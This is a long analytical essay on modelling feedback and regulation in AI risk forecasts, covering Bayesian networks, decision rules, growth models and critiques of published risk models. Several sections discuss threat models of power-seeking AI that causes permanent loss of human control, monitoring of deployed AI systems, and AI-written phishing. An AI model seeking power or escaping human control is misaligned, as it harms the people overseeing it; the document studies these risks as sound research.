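The choice of period may have hidden an effect in one study of airline safety. In her dissertation, *On the Theoretical Foundations and Principles of Organizational Safety Risk Analysis*, Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi (2007) discusses a study by Golbe that compared American airlines' profits each year with their accidents in the same year and found no statistically significant relationship between profits and safety. She objects that financial trouble probably takes time to affect safety, so a comparison within one year could easily miss the effect.

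Very short slices make the probabilities tiny and hard to estimate, and make it less plausible that the previous slice contains everything relevant. For example, it's hard to tell from last week's events alone where a bill is in the legislative process, so the modeller needs to add more stages or links from earlier slices.

The length of a time slice is hard to choose for AI risk because rival developers may react to each other much faster than legislatures act. With yearly slices, the modeller has to put some of the rivals' reactions inside a single slice, and if both rivals react to each other there, the graph has a cycle again. A thirty-year forecast would need more than 1,500 weekly slices.

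Another option is a continuous-time Bayesian network, which has no time slices. Ng's *Survey of Bayesian Models for Modelling of Stochastic Temporal Processes* covers both this kind and the usual sliced kind. Continuous-time networks use rates, such as an average of one law every four years, so each variable can change at its own speed. Rates remove the need to choose a slice length, but the modeller still has to know roughly how fast governments and companies react.

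*On the Foundations of Cycles in Bayesian Networks* warns that adding an artificial notion of time might produce spurious results if studies don't record which event came first. For example, a survey that finds more regulation in countries with more AI incidents doesn't by itself provide enough information to fill in a transition table. The modeler would have to guess whether the regulation followed the incidents or made companies report more of them.

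### Risks that change and risks nobody can see

A modeller who uses the same transition tables in every period assumes that an unregulated year of AI development is as dangerous now as it will be in a decade. That is hard to believe while capabilities are rising. The modeller can instead let the probabilities change with the date, or add a variable for capability and make it a parent of catastrophe.

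The timing of the danger matters even if its average stays the same. Suppose the chance of catastrophe in an unregulated period rises steadily from 6% to 14% over the five periods, while the chance under regulation stays at 2%. If governments never respond, the chance of catastrophe by period five is 41.1%, whether the danger rises from 6% to 14% or falls from 14% to 6%. But if governments respond to warning shots as before, the chance is 31.6% with rising danger and 35.5% with falling danger. Regulation takes time to arrive, so it reduces the risk more if the most dangerous periods come late. A static model with one overall probability of catastrophe cannot distinguish the two cases.

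The danger is also uncertain, and nobody observes it directly. A dynamic network can include it as a hidden variable that the analyst estimates from events such as warning shots. Murphy presents dynamic networks as an extension of older models with a single hidden variable. They let the modeller split the hidden state into several parts, such as the true capability of AI systems and the true quality of safety work.

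As a simple case, suppose the hazard without regulation is either 4% or 16% in every period, with equal initial probability. The average is 10%, as before. If governments never respond, the chance of catastrophe by period five is 38.3% instead of 41.0%, because catastrophe tends to come early in the high-hazard worlds and can happen only once in each. An analyst who sees five periods without a catastrophe should lower the probability of the 16% hazard from 50% to 34%. In a fuller model, governments might make the same inference and relax, creating another feedback loop.

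Hidden variables also make the calculations slower. Observing a warning shot makes its possible hidden causes informative about each other, and Murphy explains that the computation needed for an exact answer in each period generally grows exponentially with the number of hidden variables. Ten hidden yes-or-no variables have 1,024 possible combinations in each slice and more than a million possible moves from one slice to the next.

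Lasting conditions, like regulation or catastrophe, add to the difficulty because they connect neighbouring time slices. *Efficient Inference in Persistent Dynamic Bayesian Networks* considers faults that stay until someone repairs them, and finds that this persistence often makes standard exact methods impractical but also creates a regular pattern that faster methods can exploit. For AI risk, computing time is probably a smaller obstacle than estimating the probabilities. A computer can handle a dozen yes-or-no variables, but there may be no good evidence for half the entries in their probability tables.

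### Joining a network to a simulation

Engineers who assess risks in aviation and nuclear power have a similar problem. Their traditional models describe how machines fail, but organisations affect whether people maintain the machines properly, and organisations react to accidents. Pence (2020), in *Theorizing and Quantifying Organizational and Social Factors in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, calls organisational and social factors elusive contributors to accidents in these industries. *Hybrid Causal Logic Methodology for Risk Assessment* argues that risk models should include regulation and oversight among the causes, and proposes a layered model so that modellers can use a suitable technique for each part of the system.

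Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi's dissertation adds feedback to this layered approach. She considers the ban on cycles critical to Bayesian networks, and models the loops with system dynamics, which simulates quantities that accumulate, such as staff experience, and the rates that change them, such as hiring and resignations. The journal article *Incorporating organizational factors into Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) of complex socio-technical systems* (2009) also presents this hybrid approach and applies it to airline maintenance.

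The model in the dissertation works in four steps:

1. The simulation calculates how likely technicians are to make errors, given their experience, their time pressure and their commitment to safety. The formula comes from a method for estimating human error in the nuclear industry.
2. A Bayesian network combines this probability with the quality of procedures, equipment and inspections to estimate the quality of maintenance.
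3. A fault tree, which is a diagram of how smaller failures combine into larger ones, uses the quality of maintenance to estimate the chance of engine failure.
4. Event sequence diagrams follow what could happen next, such as a loss of power during landing that ends in a crash.

Results from the network can also go back into the simulation, where they affect values after a delay. The network itself never contains a cycle, because the loop passes through the simulation and through time. Putting regulation and development in different time slices avoids a cycle in the same way, but the simulation can also handle gradual changes that would need many extra variables in a network.

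In a fifteen-year simulation, an increase in technicians' errors makes managers take safety more seriously after a delay. Technicians then become more careful and errors fall. Managers pay less attention to safety in response, and errors rise again. In another run, errors stay low for about seven years, managers become complacent, and later peaks are higher than before. An average over the whole period would not show the dangerous years.

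The effect of these swings on passengers is much less clear. The overall accident risk in the fifteen-year simulation varied by less than 1%, and Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi says that only the existence of the changes is meaningful, not their size. The example covers the organisation's effect on technicians, but not on flight crews or equipment. She also assumed the values that connect accidents to the airline's finances, because realistic ones would need further research. The example shows that the techniques can work together, but it doesn't test whether the hybrid predicts accidents better than a simpler model.

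The hybrid also loses information because its simulation is deterministic and passes the network a single probability of error rather than a range of possible histories. To estimate how often bad management and bad luck coincide at an airline, an analyst would have to run the hybrid many times with different inputs.

The complacent managers do point to a weakness in the three-state example, which assumes that regulation lasts forever. Suppose instead that in each regulated period without a catastrophe, governments have a 20% chance of letting regulation lapse, and then don't act again until another warning shot. The chance of catastrophe over five periods rises only slightly, from 33.5% to 34.9%. Over twenty periods it rises from 57.9% to 75.7%, which removes about three-fifths of the benefit of responding to warning shots.

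## Governance as a rule that responds to evidence

In the three-state example, governments have a 50% chance of regulating after a warning shot. This forecast treats their response as a chance event, like the warning shot itself. A minister who reads the model may want to know what governments should do, which the forecast doesn't cover.

A modeller can treat regulation as a decision by deleting its probability table, giving each outcome a value, and searching for the choice with the best expected result. A simpler method is to write down a decision rule, which maps what people have observed to what they do, and calculate what happens if governments follow it. "Regulate after every warning shot" is one such rule, and "regulate in the third period whatever happens" is another. Testing a rule is a kind of intervention, but it replaces only regulation's probability table and keeps the arrow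 from warning shots to regulation.

It is easy to confuse the best decision in a model with a forecast of what governments will do. The best decision is a poor forecast if real governments are slow or divided. Governments can also still commit to acting every time, even if a model forecasts only a 50% chance that they will act.

### Comparing rules

The three-state example gives these results over five periods:

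| Rule | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Never regulate | 41.0% |
| Regulate after half of warning shots | 33.5% |
| Regulate after every warning shot | 28.0% |
| Regulate from the third period, whatever happens | 23.8% |
| Regulate from the start | 9.6% |

Governments that respond to every warning shot face almost three times the risk of governments that regulate from the start. Of their 28.0% risk, about 24.3 percentage points come from periods before regulation takes effect, including 10 from the first period.

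Waiting for a warning shot before regulating can help only if the warning shot comes before the catastrophe. In each unregulated period, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and the chance of a warning shot without a catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. If nobody regulates in the meantime, catastrophe comes first with probability 0.10/(0.10 + 0.27), also about 27%, no matter how governments would have responded to a warning shot.

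More frequent warnings reduce the risk of catastrophe but don't eliminate it. If regulators learned to recognise smaller incidents, and this doubled the chance of a warning shot to 60%, responding to every one would leave a 21.2% chance of catastrophe. If every unregulated period had a warning shot, the chance would be 17.0%. In the original example, a law that starts in the third period leaves a lower chance of catastrophe than responding to every warning shot, even though its timing doesn't depend on the evidence.

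These comparisons assume that a new rule leaves the other tables unchanged, which may be wrong. Developers who know that every warning shot brings regulation have a reason to hide warning shots. If they hide half, the chance of catastrophe goes back up to 33.5%, the same as if governments had responded half the time.

### The cost of regulating safe AI

In the example, regulating from the start looks best partly because regulation costs nothing and everyone knows that AI is dangerous, so there is no reason to wait.

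Suppose instead that AI might be safe. If it is dangerous, the numbers are the same as before. If it is safe, it never causes a catastrophe, but 5% of periods still have an alarming incident that looks like a warning shot. Each period of regulation costs 1% as much as a catastrophe would. The table shows the expected loss over five periods, as a percentage of the cost of a catastrophe:

| Initial probability that AI is dangerous | Never regulate | Regulate after every warning shot | Regulate from the start |
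|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 6.1 | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| 40% | 16.4 | 12.2 | 8.8 |

Of these three rules, waiting for a warning shot is best if the probability of danger is between about 4% and 23%. Below that range it is better never to regulate, and above it, it is better to regulate immediately. The case for responding to evidence therefore depends on being unsure, because someone confident that AI is dangerous or safe would learn little from an incident.

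The cost of regulation matters just as much. If a regulated period costs only 0.1% as much as a catastrophe, regulating from the start is best whenever the probability of danger exceeds about 2.4%. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give some support for a low relative cost. They calculate how much a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, and find that even a low probability justifies large investments in safety. If the planner can't eliminate the risk, it may be best not to build the technology. This baseline result can reverse only if the benefits of growing consumption have no upper limit. A real government would also consider drawbacks of regulation that this planner doesn't face, such as falling behind a rival.

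### What the decision-maker knows

A decision rule can use only information the decision-maker has at the time. Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced influence diagrams in the early 1980s to show this in a graph. An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with added nodes for decisions and the value of the outcomes. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the decision-maker knows the variable's value before choosing.

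The standard version also assumes that the decision-maker remembers everything it has seen and done. To solve the model, the modeller starts with the last decision, finds the best choice for each possible history, and then works backwards to the first. If governments decide once a year, after seeing whether there was a warning shot that year, there are 32 possible histories of warning shots by the fifth decision and 1,024 by the tenth.

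Assuming that governments have perfect memory is unrealistic, because they lose elections and staff. Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson's limited-memory influence diagrams (2001) drop this assumption, so a decision can depend only on variables with arrows into it. A modeller can then represent a regulator that sees only this year's incidents, or two agencies that don't share their files. The regulator that sees only this year's incidents has four possible deterministic rules: always regulate, never regulate, regulate only after a warning shot, or regulate only after a quiet year.

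Lauritzen and Nilsson's method for solving these diagrams improves one decision's rule at a time and holds the others fixed. It is fast, but it can miss improvements that require changing several rules together. Suppose one agency would gain from publishing its incident reports only if another agency read them, and the other agency has no reason to look for reports that don't exist. Then no single change helps, even though changing both rules together would.

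A partially observable Markov decision process is a model for repeated decisions when something important is hidden, such as how dangerous AI is. In each period there is a hidden state, an action that may change it, and an observation that gives some information about it. The decision-maker doesn't need the whole history, because the current probabilities of the hidden states contain everything relevant. These probabilities are the decision-maker's belief, and Bayes' rule updates them:

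new belief in s′ ∝ P(observation | s′, action) × Σ P(s′ | s, action) × old belief in s

The sum covers every state s that the world could have been in, and the new beliefs must add up to 1.

Suppose the initial probability of danger is 20% in the example with safe and dangerous AI. The chance of a warning shot in the first period is 27% if AI is dangerous and 5% if it is safe, so seeing one raises the probability of danger to about 57%. A quiet first period lowers it to 14%, and a second quiet period lowers it to 10%. A government could regulate whenever the probability passes a threshold that depends on the cost of regulation and the time remaining.

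Quiet periods are a weakness of this approach. If AI is dangerous, there is a 40% chance that the first two periods pass without a warning shot or a catastrophe. A government that updates correctly would then be less worried than when it started, even though the hazard is still 10%. Regulation can also hide the evidence. If strict rules can prevent both incidents and catastrophes, a long quiet period may mean either that AI is safe or that the rules are working.

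As with dynamic networks, the probabilities are probably harder to obtain than the computing time. Someone has to estimate how often safe AI would produce incidents that look like warning shots, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten.

### Automatic control of one AI system

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that continually updates its risk estimate and acts on it. They apply this to a single deployed AI system and use "regulation" to mean changing which datasets, hardware and models that system uses, not passing laws.

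CENTRY repeats four steps. It compares the AI system's behaviour with a prediction, infers which component might explain any difference, updates both the model and the rule for choosing actions, and makes a new prediction. The model has one set of hidden variables for rapidly changing behaviour and three sets that change more slowly, for the risk from data, hardware and models. The different timescales are meant to help distinguish a temporary anomaly from a lasting fault.

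Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not reveal how much each component contributes to the risk. CENTRY doesn't measure the probabilities of harmful outcomes, so it relies on a connection between unusual behaviour and harm. A system that behaved dangerously but predictably might cause little surprise.

The evidence for CENTRY so far is theoretical. Banerjee and Raju give an illustrative example and theorems, under stated assumptions, about such things as staying within a risk budget and how long detection takes. Their list of contributions doesn't include a trial on a deployed AI system. They also describe earlier work by Dixon, which represents an AI agent as a partially observable Markov decision process and uses a language model to update the beliefs. Dixon's method estimates risk but doesn't change the monitored system.

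### Safety spending that rises with wealth

Societies may also become more careful without any warning, simply because they get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety as technology advances. The hazard is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, where β > α > 0 and β > 1

Here δ̄ is a constant, and A is the level of technology, which also sets the maximum that people could consume. The planner chooses x, the share of this maximum that people actually consume. If x stays the same, better technology increases the hazard. But consumption C equals A × x, so the hazard can also be written as δ̄ × A^(α−β) × C^β. Because β is greater than α, a society that kept its consumption constant and spent all its growth on safety would become safer.

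At first the planner may spend nothing on safety, because people are poor and value additional consumption highly. During this period the hazard rises with technology. Later, people value additional consumption less and the future is worth more, so the planner gives up an increasing share of consumption for safety.

Whether this is enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more unit falls by a factor of 2^γ. If γ is greater than 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially and humanity has some chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. If γ equals 1, the hazard falls too slowly for that, and if γ is less than 1, it settles at a positive level. In both of these cases, catastrophe is certain in the long run even though the planner chooses optimally.

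Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with γ = 1.5, 2% annual growth and a hazard of about 0.1% a year today. The hazard rises for roughly another 25 years before it falls, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. The formula implies that the rate of decline eventually approaches 0.4% a year, at which the hazard takes about 170 years to halve. A forecast for the next twenty years would cover only the period when the hazard is rising.

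Faster growth reduces total risk in this model, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. In the illustration, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points. However, the planner knows the hazard and adjusts policy immediately, so safety policy never lags behind growth.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster technological growth raises the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the hazard is technology multiplied by a safety factor of (1 + t)^−2, so that safety improves over time regardless of how fast technology advances. If technology grows like (1 + t)^k with k below 1, humanity may survive, but if k is above 1, catastrophe is certain. So it matters a great deal whether safety measures for AI improve with wealth and technology or only as fast as legislatures can act.

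The argument for speed is also weaker if the danger comes from developing new technology instead of living with it. If each risky experiment has a fixed chance of causing catastrophe, doing the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, but going faster increases it if running many at once is more dangerous. In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage from the paper in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, this rate can be finite when development itself creates risk. That is an argument against permanent stagnation, but it doesn't show that AI should develop at its present speed.

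### Learning by waiting and learning by use

So far, the planner has known from the start how dangerous technology is, and has had nothing to learn. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), study a technology that raises productivity but might cause serious damage, and assume that society learns about the damage over time. In their model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually. Sectors that wait give up some productivity, but they avoid the damage if the technology turns out to be harmful. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt more slowly.

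The argument depends on where the information comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, contrasts Acemoglu and Lensman's result with work by the economist Joshua Gans, in which people learn from adoption, which generally favours adopting faster. In the three-state example, governments learn only from incidents in unregulated periods, so they would learn nothing by waiting to deploy AI. If laboratory tests could reveal the same dangers, governments could learn about them without taking the risk of deployment.

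Developers probably learn about AI risks both before and after release. Tests can find known problems, but some failures appear only when millions of people use a system. This suggests starting with limited releases and expanding them as evidence accumulates, provided developers can withdraw a system if problems emerge. A slow start matters more if copies could spread or businesses could come to depend on the system, because developers may then be unable to act on what they learn later.

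### A cap on risk and a limit on delay

Governments that slow AI development to gain time for safety research also do not know how much that research will achieve. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and to delay no level of capability by more than a year. The one-year limit represents the time a rival would need to catch up.

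In the model, one AI developer divides its computing power between customers, research on capability and research on safety. The hazard is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × pace of progress] × e^(−S)

F is capability, which runs from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The first term, h(F), is the hazard per month of operating a model at capability F, and the second is the hazard of moving to a stronger model. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves the hazard at a given capability and pace.

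Gan takes the main numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period from F = 0 to F = 1 lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control. These numbers are judgments, not estimates from data, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%.

The first important result is a minimum time for safety research:

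minimum months = ln(final hazard without safety knowledge / ceiling) / fastest possible growth of safety knowledge

The final hazard includes only the danger of operating the last model. It is about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers need to halve it about 5.8 times. At the assumed productivity, this takes at least 17.2 months, even if the developer uses all its computing power for safety. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can bring the hazard down to the ceiling within the permitted delay.

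Gan also describes a policy that can keep them if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development schedule. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so after a year the original schedule needs only one-eighth of the developer's computing power instead of half. The developer can use the rest for more safety research. At 69%, this policy reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services, including everything in the first two years. Between 57% and 69%, Gan neither finds a policy that works nor rules one out.

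A ceiling is a decision rule that responds to evidence, because the developer has to slow down until it has enough safety knowledge. It turns uncertainty about safety research into uncertainty about delay. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling delays development by a year if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Under a rule that fixes how much computing power goes to each use, the dates stay the same and the risk varies.

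In the basic scenario, a year-long pause for safety research is most useful at the start, when the current models are fairly safe and the new knowledge makes every later model safer. Starting then reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to start is after about nine months, but waiting lowers the chance only slightly, from 30% to 27%.

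### How much a slowdown delays

Limiting research often causes less delay than people expect, because computing power continues to grow. Gan derives a formula for the date t when a developer reaches a given capability, if it would have reached it at t0 without the limit:

exp(g × t) − 1 = M × (exp(g × t0) − 1)

Here g is the growth rate of research capacity, and M is the factor by which the limit divides that capacity. Suppose capacity grows at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year, a milestone is three years away, and a limit halves capacity, so M = 2. The right-hand side is 2 × (e^1.5 − 1), or about 6.96. Solving for t gives ln(7.96)/0.5, or about 4.15 years.

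Halving research capacity therefore delays the milestone by about 14 months. If capacity weren't growing, the milestone would take six years instead of three. For more distant milestones, the delay approaches but never exceeds ln(M)/g, which is about 17 months in this example. In Gan's model, research capacity grows with the square root of computing power, so to halve capacity the regulator would have to cut capability research's share of computing power by three-quarters.

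Classifying development only as "fast" or "slow" in a simple network can obscure how long a delay lasts. A permanent limit might delay a capability by little more than a year, which is useful if safety researchers need one more year but inadequate if they need ten.

Slowing down can increase the chance of catastrophe. If safety research achieves nothing, one of Gan's permanent limits raises it by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer spends longer operating dangerous models. But a year-long pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points, even without new safety knowledge. The developer waits while its models are relatively safe, then uses its additional computing power to pass through the more dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that the speed of an advance doesn't affect its danger. If rapid catching up is more dangerous than gradual progress, the benefit could disappear.

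The formula takes the growth of computing power as given. This leaves out a possible feedback loop, in which companies that can't use new chips for research might buy fewer of them, or might buy more to make up for the limit. Gan also assumes that regulators can measure the hazard and enforce the rules, that the danger ends when F reaches 1, and, in the main results, that early safety knowledge fully protects later models. A fixed deadline replaces the rival, so the rival never reacts. The assumption that regulators can measure the hazard may be the hardest to meet, because a ceiling of a few percent a month is useful only if assessors can tell 2% from 10%.

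### Who gives up computing power for safety

Safety research needs computing power, which a developer can take from its customers or from capability research. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares these two sources using almost the same model. The regulator tries to minimise the risk while limiting how much customers lose and how late each capability arrives.

Taking computing power from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but it also prolongs exposure to existing models and makes customers wait longer for better ones. The computing power could instead come from customer services. Customers lose less this way if they can use more than about 63.5% of the computing power once development is complete, because finishing quickly is then valuable to them. Below that share, they lose less if capability research slows.

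As the permitted loss to customers grows, the case for slowing research gets stronger, because each further cut to a shrinking service hurts customers more. If capability research uses more than about 64% of the developer's computing power, slowing research is the better way to free it up, however much loss to customers is permitted. Gan notes that in one leading developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of spending on computing power is for uses other than serving paying customers.

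The baseline limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the value of their services over the 18 months. Moving some of the computing power that serves customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, it falls to 14%. The best rule tested that could also slow capability research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

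Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing constant shares of computing power before knowing how well safety research works, unless that research also speeds up capability. This seems to contradict the case for adaptive rules, but it applies only to the technologies and constant-share rules that Gan tests, with one developer that obeys and has no goals of its own. The regulator is also uncertain about how safety research works, not about whether AI is dangerous. In the example with safe and dangerous AI, whether governments should regulate at all depends on whether AI is dangerous, and a single warning shot nearly triples the probability that it is.

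## How published expert-built models of AI risk treat feedback

Published models of AI risk usually cover more causes than the small examples so far, but they often leave out time. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, describes most current models as snapshots. Modellers generally know that people will react to AI incidents, but without a feedback loop they have to include the reaction in a single probability, give it its own variable, or leave it for the model's next update.

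### Correction as one step in an argument

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. It assigns each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation | 65% |
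| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

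Multiplying the probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

As a network, this is a chain in which every arrow points forwards, so damage from AI can't weaken the earlier incentives to deploy it. Carlsmith does discuss feedback, though. He expects that weaker systems may well misbehave before stronger ones do, and that people could respond to these warning shots with more research or more caution. He doesn't assume that this will be enough, because people may notice a problem without solving it, and competing developers may settle for a superficial fix. The discussion affects his result only through the probabilities in the table, mainly the 65% for serious damage and the 40% for a permanent loss of power.

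*Modeling Transformative AI Risks* (2022), by Sam Clarke, Ben Cottier and colleagues, is a much larger map of arguments about AI. Some parts include time, such as the estimates of how much computing power will be available in future years. But feedback mostly appears as a question. One such question is whether AI that improves AI research will set off an intelligence explosion, which affects how quickly AI advances. Another is whether people could correct misaligned systems after deploying them. An expert has to supply the likely result of each loop, because the model doesn't simulate it.

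Valentin Meyer's AMTAIR project (2025) uses a language model to turn texts such as Carlsmith's report into Bayesian networks. The model lists the claims in a text and the connections between them, then adds probabilities. In the network for Carlsmith's report, "corrective feedback" is a variable that depends on warning shots and on how fast capabilities grow. Using a language model makes the networks less work to build, but they still have to be acyclic, so if a text describes a full loop, the network must leave out at least one of the loop's arrows.

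### Whether one probability can include the reaction

The best defence of these static models is that they may not need a loop. An expert who estimates the chance that serious damage leads to a permanent loss of power can already take into account how governments would react. Probability theory supports this:

P(loss of power | damage) = Σ P(reaction | damage) × P(loss of power | damage, reaction)

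The sum covers every possible reaction. If the expert weights the reactions correctly, the single probability is correct, and so is the model's overall figure.

The trouble is that very different beliefs about reactions can produce the same probability. Here are two invented experts who both agree with all six of Carlsmith's numbers:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a strong response to the damage | 60% | 50% |
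| Chance of losing power after a strong response | 20% | 35% |
| Chance of losing power after a weak response | 70% | 45% |
| Average chance of losing power | 40% | 40% |
| Overall risk of catastrophe | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Overall risk if a treaty guarantees a strong response | 2.6% | 4.5% |

Expert A thinks the treaty would halve the risk, while Expert B thinks it would reduce the risk by only an eighth. This disagreement doesn't appear in Carlsmith's six numbers, although it is what a government considering the treaty would most want to know.

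The treaty could also affect earlier premises. If developers expected governments to step in, they might deploy AI less carefully. If this raised the chance of trillion-dollar damage from 65% to 80%, the overall risk under the treaty would be 3.2% according to Expert A and 5.5% according to Expert B, who should now oppose it. A modeller who changed only the chance of losing power would miss this effect.

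Even the overall figure is easy to get wrong. To estimate the chance of losing power, an expert has to imagine that AI has already done over $1 trillion of damage, which is evidence that society reacts badly. Suppose society is equally likely to be good or bad at responding to early warnings. The probability of serious damage is 40% if it is good and 90% if it is bad, which averages to Carlsmith's 65%. The probability that damage then leads to a permanent loss of power is 20% if society is good at responding and 60% if it is bad, which averages to his 40%.

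But that average uses the wrong weights. Once the damage has happened, there is a 69% chance that society is bad at responding, so the chance of losing power is about 48%. Using this figure raises the estimate of overall risk from 5.1% to 6.1%. Carlsmith warns that arguments with many premises can produce estimates that are too low.

A modeller can fix part of this without a feedback loop by making the reaction its own variable and asking experts about it separately, as some forecasters do with conditional trees. This would show where the two experts disagree about the treaty. The modeller would still have to ask them how developers would behave under it.

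### Defences that stay the same

Reactions are faster in cybersecurity, so a model that treats them as fixed goes out of date sooner. In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues say that a typical model shows a likely attack against an assumed state of the defences. But attackers and defenders adapt to each other during a single attack, which may last hours or weeks, and both sides' usual methods change from month to month. One representative attack might therefore not cover the risk for a year, let alone several.

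Jackson and colleagues' white paper, which recommended Bayesian networks for modelling AI-enabled cyberattacks, includes an illustrative network for phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or money. Some variables describe the attack, such as how well the AI writes, and others describe the defence, such as email filtering. These all lead to a final variable, whether an employee opens a malicious email.

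An opened email might make a company tighten its filters, and tighter filters might make attackers change their emails, but the network ends before either reaction. Jackson and colleagues list how often organisations retrain their detection systems among the data that could inform the defence variables. This would provide some information about how quickly organisations react, but not about what prompts them to react.

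The defences a model assumes can greatly change its estimates. The white paper cites a 2024 study by Fredrik Heiding and colleagues in which fully automated AI phishing had a click-through rate of 54%, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false positives. If a company used an equally good filter on the automated emails, and attackers didn't change them, only about 1.5% of the emails would get a click. An analyst could justify using either 54% or 1.5% in the network, depending on which companies have such filters and how long attackers take to get around them.

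The workshop paper, which shares several authors with the white paper, does mention the ban on cycles. Jackson and colleagues write that standard networks "cannot directly represent recursive feedback loops without additional extensions".

Abandoning networks wouldn't solve the problem, though. The workshop paper also covers a method by Malcolm Murray and colleagues (2025), which combines the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the harm they do. Analysts start with historical data and estimate how much AI changes each quantity. Historical success rates reflect the defences in place at the time, so analysts have to adjust for any later improvements themselves.

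The workshop paper suggests that many of these models give a lower bound on risk, because they cover only some of the ways an attack could happen. But if defences would improve, a model that holds them fixed overestimates the risk from the attacks it does cover. A model with both faults could therefore overestimate or underestimate the total risk.

### Chains from capability to harm

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for a much wider range of risks. Assessors trace chains of causes from features of an AI system, such as its capabilities, knowledge or access to other systems, to harm to people, society or nature. In one example, advanced reasoning allows an AI system to exploit a security flaw, which disrupts critical infrastructure and so harms society. Assessors estimate the chance of each step given the steps before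 it.

Wisakanto and colleagues recognise that feedback between technical and social systems can multiply harm, and they criticise traditional methods for missing it, but their own chains run in one direction. Assessors can use "propagation operators", such as accumulation and compounding, to describe how a risk changes between steps. These can stand in for a reinforcing loop because they let a small harm grow into a large one without an arrow back to the start. The main discussion's example operators mostly concern harm that spreads or grows, so an assessor would probably have to include a balancing reaction, such as new regulation, in the probability of a step.

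They also suggest Bayesian networks, but to connect chains that share causes. They list "feedback loop mapping" separately, among techniques that assessors could use to explore possible risks. An assessor who found a loop that way would still have to turn it into a chain before scoring it.

The scores are coarse enough that leaving out a feedback loop may not change them. The highest of the nine likelihood levels runs from odds of 1:1 to odds of 1:10. In the three-state example, the chance of catastrophe is 41.0% with no regulation and 9.6% with regulation from the start. Both fall in that level, as do the results for all the policies in between. Wide bands are sensible when evidence is thin, and assessors record their reasoning as well as the score. But a government that saw only the likelihood score couldn't tell that never regulating is more than four times as likely to lead to catastrophe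 as regulating from the start.

When several scenarios concern the same group of system characteristics, the method's summary also reports the highest risk level among them instead of averaging over society's reactions. A scenario in which governments respond badly can therefore set the level by itself. This is useful for a warning because an average could hide the bad reaction, but a policy that makes a good reaction more likely might not change the reported level.

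### The cost of modelling the reaction

In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues mention three ways to model the reactions explicitly: time slices, functions that describe how defenders respond, and explicit feedback between attack and defence. They consider all three technically feasible, but warn that using them substantially increases the number of parameters and the uncertainty.

Suppose a criminal group attacks a company once a month and AI gives each attack a 20% chance of success. A static model needs only these two numbers to predict an average of 2.4 successful attacks a year.

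Now suppose that after a successful attack, the company has a 50% chance of upgrading its defences in time for the next month. The upgrade reduces the chance of a successful attack to 5%, but each month the attackers have a 10% chance of finding a way around it, which returns the chance of success to its original level. The expected number of successful attacks in the first year falls to about 1.8. If the company upgraded after every successful attack, the expected number would be about 1.5.

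The static model can't estimate the benefit of upgrading more reliably, because it has no parameter for upgrades. But the new model needs four parameters instead of one, and the company may not have good evidence for any of the additional three. The parameters may also be correlated, since attackers who are good at breaking into old systems are probably good at getting around new ones. Jackson and colleagues note that the number of pairs that could be correlated grows quadratically, from ten pairs with five parameters to forty-five with ten. Most current models assume that their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified according to the workshop paper.

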